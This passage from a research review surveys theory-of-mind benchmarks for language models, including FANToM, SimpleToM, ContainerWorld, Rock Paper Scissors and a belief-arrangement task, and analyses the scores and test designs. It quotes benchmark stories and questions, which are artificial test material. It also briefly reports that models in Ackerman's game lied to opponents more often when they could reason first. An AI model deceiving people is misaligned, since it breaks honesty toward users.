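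Among the 17 models, larger ones did better when the character had a false belief and worse when he had a true one. Training to follow instructions reduced part of the verb effect. Training for reasoning raised overall accuracy but made the models' answers depend more on the verb. The test measured only the models' immediate predictions, using the probability of the location as the next words of the passage, so a model that wrote out its steps first might do better.

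Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that associations with "thinks" and with typical false-belief stories can help or hinder any reasoning the models do, but they don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind. Another possible explanation is that a model completing a passage predicts what a writer would put next, and writers often use "thinks" because the character is wrong. Asking a direct question might reduce this problem, but when Trott and colleagues tried it on 21 instruction-tuned models, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models didn't improve. Both studies used only two kinds of ending, so other verbs, such as "believes" or "assumes", might give different results.

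### Reasoning models on altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested reasoning models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model with its thinking switched on. They also ran Claude with thinking off. Because Ullman's stories might by now be in the training data, they wrote a new story for each of his alterations. An answer earned full credit if both it and its explanation were right, and half credit if the explanation came close or the model corrected itself.

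All the models got full marks on the standard first-order Sally-Anne stories. They also handled most of the altered versions that GPT-3.5 had failed. On 14 questions about seven of the altered stories, Claude scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without it, while GPT-5 scored 9.5. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude without thinking answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, reasoning that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys.

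Two alterations remained hard for every model. In one, Lin moves Adu's flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while Adu is away. In the other, Lin moves the flower from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase. In both, Adu then comes back into the room. GPT-5 earned half credit on the first story, and every other score on the two stories was zero. De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the difference is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. However, Claude's summary of its reasoning for the second story included "This is a classic false belief task", which looks more like recognition of a familiar story type. The researchers acknowledge that possibility but favour their explanation about picturing the room.

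The wording of these stories makes the zeros weaker evidence against the models than they seem. Neither story says that Adu looks around or sees the flower, and both say that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. "Adu will look for the flower" even suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. In his version with the cat on top of the containers, Ullman had added that John looks around, but the new story drops that sentence. A follow-up could use Pi and colleagues' method, adding first that Adu looks around and then that he sees the flower on the suitcase. If the models switched to the suitcase after the first addition, their original answers would seem more defensible as a reading of an unclear story. If they switched only after the second, they would be missing the same kind of step that GPT-4 missed with Anna.

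De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Kim and colleagues obtained in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi. The true-belief questions are the ones to watch:

| | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
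| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More effort made o3-mini almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on questions about true ones, so its average didn't change. The extra reasoning seems to have made it more likely to treat characters as mistaken whether or not they were. In contrast, o1's true-belief score rose with effort, though only to 49%.

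De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a new kind of theory of mind. The comparison between Claude with and without thinking supports the claim about robustness, but it used one story per alteration and found a difference of only three points. The ToMi results suggest that the gain in robustness can be uneven. None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models still fail when the flower is on the suitcase.

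## Agreement among linked questions about one belief

A tester can also keep the story the same and ask several different questions about it. Linked-question consistency is agreement among the answers to questions that depend on the same belief. For example, if Anne moved the marble out of the basket while Sally was out of the room, then Sally thinks it is still in the basket, she can't tell a friend where it really is, and she doesn't belong on a list of people who know. All three answers follow from the fact that Sally didn't see Anne move the marble.

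A test of linked questions is harder to pass by association than one that repeats or rewords a question, because a single association with the word "basket" can't supply different kinds of answers, such as a place, a yes or no, and a list of names.

A model's answers to linked questions can agree with one another and still be wrong, for example if they all reflect the same misreading of the story. Many tests count a set of questions only if every answer is right, so their scores mix consistency with accuracy.

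### A conversation that Alec partly missed

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) contains linked questions about 256 conversations in which people leave and come back. A language model generated the conversations, and human annotators checked them.

In one of them, Zachary, Hazel and Cory compare their retirement savings. Hazel says that she pays into an individual retirement account and invests in index funds, then leaves to look after her pet. Alec comes back and asks what the others were talking about. They tell him about retirement planning, but nobody repeats what Hazel invests in. The questions fall into three families:

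| Family | What the model has to answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | What Alec believes Hazel has been investing in | He doesn't know |
| Answerability | Who knows the correct answer to "What kind of funds has Hazel been investing in?" | Hazel, Zachary and Cory |
| Information access | Who knows that Hazel invests in index funds and a retirement account | Hazel, Zachary and Cory |

Each family of questions has two forms. The model answers the belief question in its own words and then by choosing between two options. For the other two families, it lists the names and then answers yes or no for each character.

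If a model chooses "Alec does not know" for the belief question and then lists Hazel, Zachary, Cory and Alec as the people who know, its answers contradict each other. Simple rules also fail here, because listing everyone wrongly includes Alec, and listing whoever is there at the end includes Alec and leaves out Hazel. In the belief questions, the wrong option shares more words with the conversation than the right one, so a model that relies on word overlap will tend to answer wrongly.

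Kim and colleagues' main score is the share of question sets in which a model correctly answers every type of question about the same piece of information, excluding free-response questions. The table gives this score, the scores for two of the question families, and the product of those two scores. The product is the share of sets that would have both families right if errors in one were unrelated to errors in the other. The models are from 2023, so their scores are only of historical interest. The prompts for all models except Flan-T5 included an instruction to think step by step.

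| | Answerability all right | Information access all right | Product | Every type right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.6% | 90.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, accessed in June | 40.2% | 57.7% | 23.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, same version, accessed in October | 31.4% | 41.1% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| ChatGPT | 20.7% | 17.1% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.0% | 7.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on other FANToM conversations | 55.9% | 54.4% | 30.4% | 53.7% |

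The students' score isn't directly comparable with the models' because the students answered fewer questions per set. Eleven students answered 32 sets and got 28 of them (87.5%) fully right. They weren't asked the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists. A model had to answer about a dozen questions correctly per set, so occasional mistakes made it more likely to fail a set. But even if the students had made independent mistakes at the same rate on the extra questions, they would still have gotten roughly 60% to 70% of the sets fully right, far more than GPT-4.

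### Scattered slips or one shared mistake

If a model works out once who heard what and answers every question from that, its mistakes on the two families should fall in the same sets, and the last column should be close to the lower of the two family scores. If its answers come from separate sources, the last column should be closer to the product of the two scores.

The scores for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are close to the product, so it's unlikely that a single judgement about who knew what produced all their answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the last column also includes the belief questions. Errors on those questions lower its scores and could hide a stronger connection between the other two families.

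Kim and colleagues measured how often a model's answers to answerability and information-access questions about the same character agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. In June, GPT-4's answers agreed 66.8% of the time, or 73.4% with step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 2, step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement from 43.3% to 24.3%.

The form of the question also affected the kind of error. When models listed names, they more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did. With yes-or-no questions, the more common error was saying that someone who knew did not. If a model had determined whether Cory heard Hazel, its answer should be the same in both formats.

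The exception is Flan-T5, which scored about as well as people on individual types of question after training on other FANToM conversations. It still did much worse than people on complete sets, and Kim and colleagues conclude that coherent reasoning is hard to achieve even with training. However, its answers were highly consistent. It got information access right in 54.4% of sets, and almost all of those sets (53.7% of the total) were right throughout. It seems to have had trouble with some conversations rather than with keeping its answers consistent.

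This consistency may have come from the question format. In FANToM, the answerability and information-access questions about a fact always have the same answer, and a model can learn this from examples. For a model that has learned it, linked questions work more like rewordings of one question, so they are most informative for models that haven't trained on that set of questions.

*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also includes several questions about many of its stories. When each question was scored separately, the best GPT-4 version averaged 75.3% and people averaged 85.4%. The gap widened under a stricter standard that required a fuller understanding of the story. But the questions about a story don't always depend on one belief. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition, and the questions are about what he probably feels and why he might feel guilty instead of proud. A model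 can get one right and the other wrong without contradicting itself.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, use stories of two sentences, which leave little to remember. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

- **Awareness:** is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (no)
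- **Behaviour:** will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (pay)
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (yes)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model has to infer that Mary doesn't know what is in the closed can because nobody can see into it. Language models wrote 3,600 stories in ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand sales, locked phones and undisclosed side effects of medicines. Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three annotators all accepted.

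The latest version of the paper, from 2026, covers 21 models. Guessing would give 50% on each question, and these are the results for 13 of the models:

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 91.8% | 22.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 38.5% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
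| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| o3-mini | 85.4% | 66.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest judgement score, 65.8%, which was still 31.5 points below its awareness score. The newest model in the paper is GPT-5, from August 2025, so these results don't show how 2026 frontier models would do.

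Many of the judgement scores are far below chance. Claude 3 Opus called an ordinary action unreasonable in nine stories out of ten, too often to be guessing, and answered as if the character knew what the reader knows. Gu and colleagues also had people answer the questions for 50 of the stories, and the people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did.

Gu and colleagues went through each story's questions in order and recorded the first wrong answer. The accuracies in the table limit how often each question could have been the first one missed. GPT-5's first wrong answer was on awareness in 1.5% of stories, on behaviour in about 35% and on judgement in at least 23%. It got all three right in at most 40%. DeepSeek-R1's first wrong answer was on awareness in 2.7% of stories, on behaviour in about 25% and on judgement in at least 5%.

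The paper gives enough detail about Llama 3.1 8B to check whether its answers are connected. The model got behaviour wrong and judgement right in 33% of stories, and the reverse in 17%. It therefore got both right in about 21.5%. If the two answers were independent, this figure would be 21.0%. Whether the model correctly predicted what Mary would do is therefore almost no help in predicting whether it judged her correctly, although both answers depend on her not knowing about the mould.

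SimpleToM's awareness scores are also hard to interpret because the character is always unaware, so the right answer to the awareness question is always no. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, scored 91.8%, while the 3B model in the same family scored 62.1%. The smaller model is unlikely to understand people better, and may just tend to answer no. Gu and colleagues used only stories with unaware characters because, when a character knows the truth, a model gives the same answer whether it relies on the character's belief or on the facts. This reasoning holds for a single story, but adding true-belief controls like Kosinski's, such as a version in which a shop assistant warns Mary about the mould, would expose a model that always assumes ignorance.

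### Reminding the model of its own answer

Gu and colleagues tested several kinds of help on three models. One was a reminder, which put the awareness question and the model's own answer to it into the prompt before the next question. Another was an instruction to think carefully about what each person is aware of. Each cell gives accuracy on behaviour, then on judgement:

| Help | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
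|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% / 15.3% | 58.2% / 10.0% | 67.0% / 24.9% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% / 39.2% | 57.2% / 35.2% | 77.2% / 39.4% |
| Reminder | 82.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 25.8% | 96.9% / 84.1% |
| Step by step, with attention to awareness | 87.4% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 79.9% | 92.7% / 77.8% |
| Reminder and attention to awareness | 93.5% / 94.7% | 94.9% / 90.7% | 96.9% / 96.5% |

General reasoning helped less because the models often reasoned about the wrong thing. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. With the instruction about awareness, it noted that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and would probably offer to help carry the toolbox.

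Neither form of help adds facts to the story. The models could therefore mostly predict a character's behaviour from what the character was aware of, but often didn't without help. Gu and colleagues regard the need for such specific hints as a sign of fragility. The hints also reveal what the tester is interested in, and a chatbot user wouldn't normally provide that information.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) calls recognising a mental state "explicit" theory of mind and using it to predict or evaluate behaviour "applied" theory of mind. It defines the gap as accuracy on explicit questions minus accuracy on applied ones, and investigates whether the gap reflects a missing ability or a failure to use one. The researchers tested three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks.

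They compared reminders with two further kinds of help. In one, the prompt included answered examples, which for SimpleToM meant a single behaviour question from the same family of scenarios. In the other, the model trained briefly on such examples just before each test question, adjusting a small number of added parameters that the researchers then reset. These are the SimpleToM results, again with behaviour first and judgement second:

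| | No help | Reminder | Answered example | Reminder and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.7% / 74.0% | 62.0% / 85.4% | 60.5% / 45.4% | 66.4% / 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% / 26.2% | 63.2% / 34.0% | 66.0% / 14.0% | 69.7% / 33.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 69.6% / 3.1% | 74.8% / 17.6% | 73.4% / 26.8% | 77.3% / 18.7% |

Saxena and colleagues attribute part of the gap to models failing, under ordinary prompting, to use abilities they have. They don't claim that the rest shows a missing ability, because other kinds of help might work. They also point out that the help might have supplied the necessary knowledge, so an improvement doesn't prove the model already had it.

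With the answered example, Llama's behaviour score more than doubled, but its judgement score fell by almost half. If the example had made Llama track what characters know, both scores should have risen. Llama may instead have learned to choose what an unaware person would do, which is always the right answer to a behaviour question. GPT-oss improved on both, so this explanation may not hold for every model.

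The gap between explicit and applied questions also depends on the benchmark. It was 21 to 72 points on SimpleToM but at most 8.5 points on OpenToM. OpenToM's explicit questions are about attitudes, and its applied questions are about the consequences of moving an object. These are less closely linked than SimpleToM's questions, so a small gap doesn't show that the answers are consistent with each other.

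Even on SimpleToM, the size of the gap depends on how the researchers read off the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 74.0% on judgement in Saxena and colleagues' study but 23.4% in Gu and colleagues' paper, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.2% and 54.6% respectively. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the full answer options, whereas Gu and colleagues had the model reply with a letter. This may explain much of the difference, and it means the scores can't be compared directly.

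### Does a wrong judgement contradict the belief?

A model needs some knowledge of how people shop to infer that Mary will pay from the fact that she doesn't know about the mould. To call her behaviour reasonable, it also needs a standard of what is reasonable. It could therefore be right about what Mary knows but wrong about whether she will pay or whether her behaviour is reasonable, without contradicting itself.

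This objection is weak against the behaviour questions. Mary can't report mould she doesn't know about, whatever her shopping habits. The annotators also had to agree that each action was likely only if the character was unaware, or only if she was aware. A model that calls Mary unaware and then predicts that she will report the mould has given inconsistent answers.

The judgement questions are more open to other interpretations. Gu and colleagues didn't ask the annotators who selected the stories whether the behaviour was reasonable. The question also states that the character did one thing "and not" the other, which could suggest she had a choice between them. Someone who judges actions by their results could call buying mouldy crisps unreasonable while accepting that Mary didn't know about the mould. Gu and colleagues tested three models with other wordings, such as asking whether the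 action was wrong, and accuracy never exceeded 30%. But these wordings kept the contrast between the two actions, so the results don't rule this reading out.

One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors fits the objection well. William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker invites him to a volleyball tournament and expects him to accept enthusiastically. Claude's answer was that this is unreasonable "regardless of awareness of the specific issue", because the coworker should have considered that William might not want to play. That is an opinion about manners, and it is consistent with the coworker not knowing about the bite.

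But the objection can't easily explain most of Claude's errors, because the reminder raised its judgement score from 24.9% to 84.1% and included nothing about what is reasonable. The objection may explain more of the errors by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which stayed below 50% with the reminder. They reached 86.7% and 79.9% when told to think about awareness, though, so they could apply the expected standard.

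The objection mostly doesn't apply to FANToM, because its questions are about who knows what. The answerability questions do require an extra step, since the model must first work out the fact. If it wrongly concludes that Hazel invests in mutual funds, it may think Alec knows this, because he hears the others mention mutual funds. Some belief questions also require a guess. In another conversation, Gina misses Anna's explanation of how she stays motivated to exercise, then hears Anna say that she likes energetic music. The official answer is that Gina believes music motivates Anna, but Gina might equally have no opinion.

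The information-access questions avoid both problems because they state the fact, so the model only has to say who knows it. If a model leaves Alec off the list of people who know the fact and then answers yes when asked whether he knows it, the two answers contradict each other regardless of any norm, habit or misread fact.

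## Predicting actions, inferring beliefs and acting on them

Most of the linked questions so far go from what a character saw to what she believes or does. People also reason in the other direction. If Sally wants her marble and walks straight to the box, she probably thinks it is in there, so perhaps somebody told her that Anne moved it.

The strictest consistency requirement is that a language model use a single causal model of the mind, meaning one set of principles about how beliefs and desires lead to actions. It should use these principles both to predict an action from a belief and a desire and to infer the belief or desire from the action. A tester can therefore check the language model's inferences against its predictions, even if neither resembles what a person would say.

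### Working backwards from an action

Suppose a language model predicts that someone who likes apples will open a certain box with a probability of 0.95, and that someone who doesn't like them will open it with a probability of 0.10. Suppose also that, before seeing what the person does, it considers both kinds of person equally likely. This starting probability is the prior. If the person then opens the box, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she likes apples:

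P(likes | opens) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.90

This is a Bayesian inversion, because it turns predictions about actions into conclusions about minds. If the tester asks directly how likely it is that a person who opened the box likes apples, the model should answer about 0.90. An answer of 0.60 is inconsistent with the model's predictions, because it implies that people who like apples are only 1.5 times as likely to open the box as people who don't, and the ratio in its predictions is 9.5.

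The result also depends on the prior. An answer of 0.60 would be consistent for a model whose prior was that only 14% of people like apples, and 0.95 would be consistent if its prior was two-thirds. A tester who assumes equal priors can therefore mistake an unusual prior for an inconsistency.

### Fruit in a room, films at a festival

In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o for three properties they think any theory of mind must have. Coherence means combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically, abstractness means applying the same principles in different settings, and consistency means making predictions and inferences that agree with each other.

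In their first setting, ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds. He likes at least one of the two fruits and may dislike the other. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open.

Nine combinations of beliefs, three of likes and dislikes, and nine of actual contents make 9 × 3 × 9 = 243 configurations. The researchers tested them all and treated the token probabilities of "box" and "basket" as GPT-4o's confidence in each action. Since Jason can't see the fruit, the actual contents shouldn't affect the prediction. The 243 prompts therefore contain 27 different states of mind, each repeated with nine arrangements of fruit.

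MovieWorld is meant to share its logical structure. The character is at a foreign film festival where he can't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and both last two hours, so he can't see both in full. Each is an action film, a romance or an action romance. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket.

### Are the predictions coherent?

The researchers compared GPT-4o with a rule for how a sensible person would act, and with simpler rules that leave something out. Under the full rule, Jason walks to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket does. GPT-4o agreed with the full rule more than with any other in both worlds. An earlier manuscript by Muchovej and colleagues gives the percentages, including these:

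| What the rule considers | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and cost | 87.2% | 60.1% |
| Desires and cost | 65.8% | 49.0% |
| Cost only (always the box or the earlier film) | 74.1% | 45.3% |
| Beliefs and desires | 28.0% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o agreed with the full rule in 87.2% of cases, only slightly more than a program that always answered "box", which would agree in 85%. The 36 prompts in which Jason should cross the room are more informative. If GPT-4o always named one of the two containers, the percentages imply that it got 34 of these 36 right but also sent him across the room unnecessarily in 29 of the other 207.

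By the same calculation, GPT-4o chose the later film in MovieWorld in all 36 cases where the rule calls for it, but also in 97 of the other 207. Its answers evidently took into account when the character expected to dislike the earlier film. By the rule's standard, its mistake was making him wait unnecessarily. Muchovej and colleagues suggest that agreement dropped because the character had to weigh time instead of effort.

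The two worlds aren't quite equivalent, because Jason can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but a viewer can't watch only the action in an action romance. Someone who dislikes romance might sensibly wait for a pure action film, and someone who likes both genres might wait for one that combines them. The rule's answer is therefore not clearly right in these cases, but they make up 36 of the 207 prompts, so they can't explain most of the extra waiting.

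### Do the principles carry over?

To test abstractness, the researchers also gave GPT-4o the action and asked for what was missing. Given Jason's desires, it inferred his beliefs; given his beliefs, it inferred his desires; and given neither, it inferred both. They then correlated its probabilities in ContainerWorld with those for the matching prompts in MovieWorld:

| What GPT-4o had to give | Prompts per world | Correlation | 95% interval |
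|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 243 | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs | 54 | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 162 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 18 | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

If GPT-4o applied one abstract theory to two equivalent worlds, all four correlations should be close to 1. Only its belief inferences correlated well across the two. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o doesn't, on the whole, have an abstract model of other minds.

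A difference in how inconvenient the choices are could produce some of the same pattern. Crossing a room for the basket is strong evidence that Jason dislikes what he expects in the box. If GPT-4o treats waiting for a film as a minor inconvenience, choosing the later film is much weaker evidence about what someone likes. A reasoner using the same theory in both worlds would then make different inferences in each. Comparing predictions and inferences within one world avoids this problem.

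### Do predictions and inferences fit together?

Muchovej and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. For the strict measure, they inverted GPT-4o's action predictions, as in the apple example, and correlated the result with its direct inferences. GPT-4o did badly in both worlds. A short version of the study in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports no positive correlation. The earlier manuscript shows the correlations only in charts, with scales that run from −0.3 to 0.1 for ContainerWorld and from 0 to 0.8 for MovieWorld, which suggests much higher correlations in MovieWorld.

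The lenient measure feeds the inferred state of mind back into GPT-4o's own predictions and checks whether they reproduce the action. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples and thinks the box holds only apples. The inference passes if GPT-4o predicts that someone with this belief and this dislike would walk to the basket. This test needs no prior, and several different inferences can pass. These are the pass rates in the earlier manuscript:

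| Inference | ContainerWorld | MovieWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Desires | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| Beliefs and desires together | 55.6% | 88.9% |

The bottom row is the easiest to interpret. Its 18 prompts pair each of the nine arrangements of fruit, or of films, with both actions. A model that ignored the character's action would infer the same state of mind for both actions. That state of mind would predict only one of them, so the model would pass nine times out of 18. GPT-4o passed ten times in ContainerWorld and 16 times in MovieWorld.

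Muchovej and colleagues conclude from the two measures that GPT-4o's action predictions are unrelated to its inferences. This is a fair description of the joint inferences in ContainerWorld, but not in MovieWorld. GPT-4o was more consistent with itself in MovieWorld than in ContainerWorld, although it agreed less with the human-like rule in MovieWorld. This supports the researchers' decision to test consistency separately from resemblance to people.

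The results have other limits:

- **One old model.** The researchers tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expected other models to do similarly but didn't check.
- **Assumed priors.** They didn't ask GPT-4o for its priors. Its prompts stated what the containers really held, and it might reasonably have thought that Jason's beliefs were probably true. An inversion that treats all beliefs as equally likely would count this as an inconsistency.
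- **Probabilities from a forced format.** GPT-4o had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, and the researchers read the probabilities of particular words in that answer. These may differ from its stated confidence.
- **No human participants.** The researchers expected correlations close to 1, but the study doesn't show whether people would achieve them.

Researchers repeating the test with a current model could ask for its priors and collect stated probabilities as well. They could also replace the films with something divisible, such as two market stalls that open at different times.

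### Predicting a move and playing against it

A model could pass both consistency measures and still fail to act on what it has inferred. SimpleToM's questions about Mary and the mouldy crisps showed a similar gap, but the model only had to predict what someone else would do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, study models that have to act themselves. They call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. In their view, most benchmarks measure only the literal kind and so can't show whether a model can adapt to a new partner.

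The researchers' simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, which is how many fewer points per round a player scores than with the best possible play. A player that chooses at random averages 0 points per round instead of the possible 1, so its regret is 1.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Actual regret | Regret if it had played against its predictions |
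|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than at random. Mixtral played better, but still lost more than ten times as many points as it would have by playing the best response to its own predictions. Even when Riemer and colleagues put the opponent's next move in the prompt, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.238.

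These predictions need very little theory of mind. After 50 rounds of "Rock", a model can predict another "Rock" by continuing the sequence, without attributing any belief or desire to the opponent. Accuracy also depended on the prompt format. Mixtral scored 96.7% when it continued a record of the game, 59.6% when the researchers posed the prediction as a question, and 33.5%, about the same as guessing, with step-by-step reasoning. Mixtral may therefore not have had the prediction available in a form it could use to choose a move.

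The distilled DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, shows the opposite gap. It played slightly better than the simple learning program even though it predicted the opponent much less accurately. Riemer and colleagues find this puzzling, but a player can notice that "Paper" keeps winning without predicting the opponent's next move. This approach would be less useful against an opponent who changes moves. When the opponent played tit for tat, responding to the model's moves, the model's regret rose to 0.906.

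### Asking, telling or passing

Three 2026 studies test newer models on actions that depend more clearly on what someone knows. In the March study, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people in a text game between two teams of two. Only players who are in the room see objects being put into containers or moved between them. The tester then announces which player must name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can give up half a point to ask or tell a player something, or it can pass and lose nothing.

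If a teammate has to answer and has missed the last change, the model should tell her what is in the container. If her belief is true, it should pass. Each action is correct in half the situations, so a model that always tells scores 50%. The table compares this task with a plain question about what the teammate believes when her belief is false. The final column shows the results when the prompt replaced the story with a list of who knew or believed what. None of the models could write out its reasoning before answering.

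| | States the false belief | Chooses the right action | Chooses the right action with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 60.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.0% | 56.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 63.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 53.3% | 100% |

Most of these models could report a false belief but acted little better than a program with one fixed response. Without written reasoning, models tended to tell their teammate things she already believed. In one case, player B left after watching an orange go into the bag, and then had to say what was in it. Claude Opus 4.6 spent half a point telling B about the orange. When it could reason first, it noted that B had seen the orange go in, and it chose to pass.

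Ackerman concludes that the models struggled to track beliefs in a form they could use to choose an action. The list of beliefs may also have helped by drawing attention to what mattered, as reminders did in SimpleToM. Either way, the final column shows that most of these models understood the rules and could work out the right action from a stated belief.

Another result suggests that some of the models were inferring the players' beliefs. Their scores fell when the story included more changes in what the players knew, but extra events that changed nobody's knowledge had no consistent effect.

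The newest models matched people at modelling others, even without written reasoning. No model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance without reasoning, but several recent ones reached the human level with it. In one story, an apple goes into a box and the model's character leaves while the others stay. GPT-5 without reasoning chose to pass, as if nothing could have changed, and with reasoning it asked its teammate. The human scores come from ten people recruited through online channels about AI alignment, so they only show that the game is playable, and Ackerman doesn't use them for finer comparisons.

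In some rounds, the best move was to lie to an opponent who knew the right answer. Models that could reason first lied more often and more skilfully. The latest versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than earlier ones, and Ackerman thinks this may be because of how their character was trained. A low score on these rounds may therefore reflect unwillingness to deceive rather than an inability to work out what the opponent believes.

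### Arranging what somebody will believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the false-belief task. The model has to give a character a specified belief by moving people and objects. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The characters always go where the model sends them, so it doesn't have to persuade them.

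The researchers gave 600 such tasks to six models. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so one person attempted each task. The models also answered questions about a story in which the same goals had already come about, and passed only if they answered every question correctly. These are the results on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| | Answers the questions | Brings about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
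| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0% |

GPT-5 was the only model that did better than people, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significantly different from them. The human score is a modest benchmark, though. The participants were paid online workers who had passed two practice tasks. They used a click-and-drag display because participants in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text.

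For the three models in the middle of the table, acting was much harder than answering. A plan has to achieve all the goals at once, whereas the model can consider each question separately. GPT-5 did about equally well on both, but often not on the same tasks. It passed both versions of 62.7% of the tasks, compared with the 61.1% expected if its two results were unrelated. In 74 cases it brought about the beliefs but failed the questions.

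Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks in which they act. Another possible explanation is that a model can choose a simple way to reach its goal when it acts, while the questions may be about a more complicated story. In that case, the mismatch wouldn't mean that GPT-5 had contradicted itself about any one story.

The researchers also report that GPT-5's results varied more than people's across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. Its pass rates on the false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, but with 88 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce that much spread. The combined results from all the models are stronger evidence that setting matters. Compared with the government building, the models did worse at the wedding reception and better in the hotel.

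### Choosing the same word

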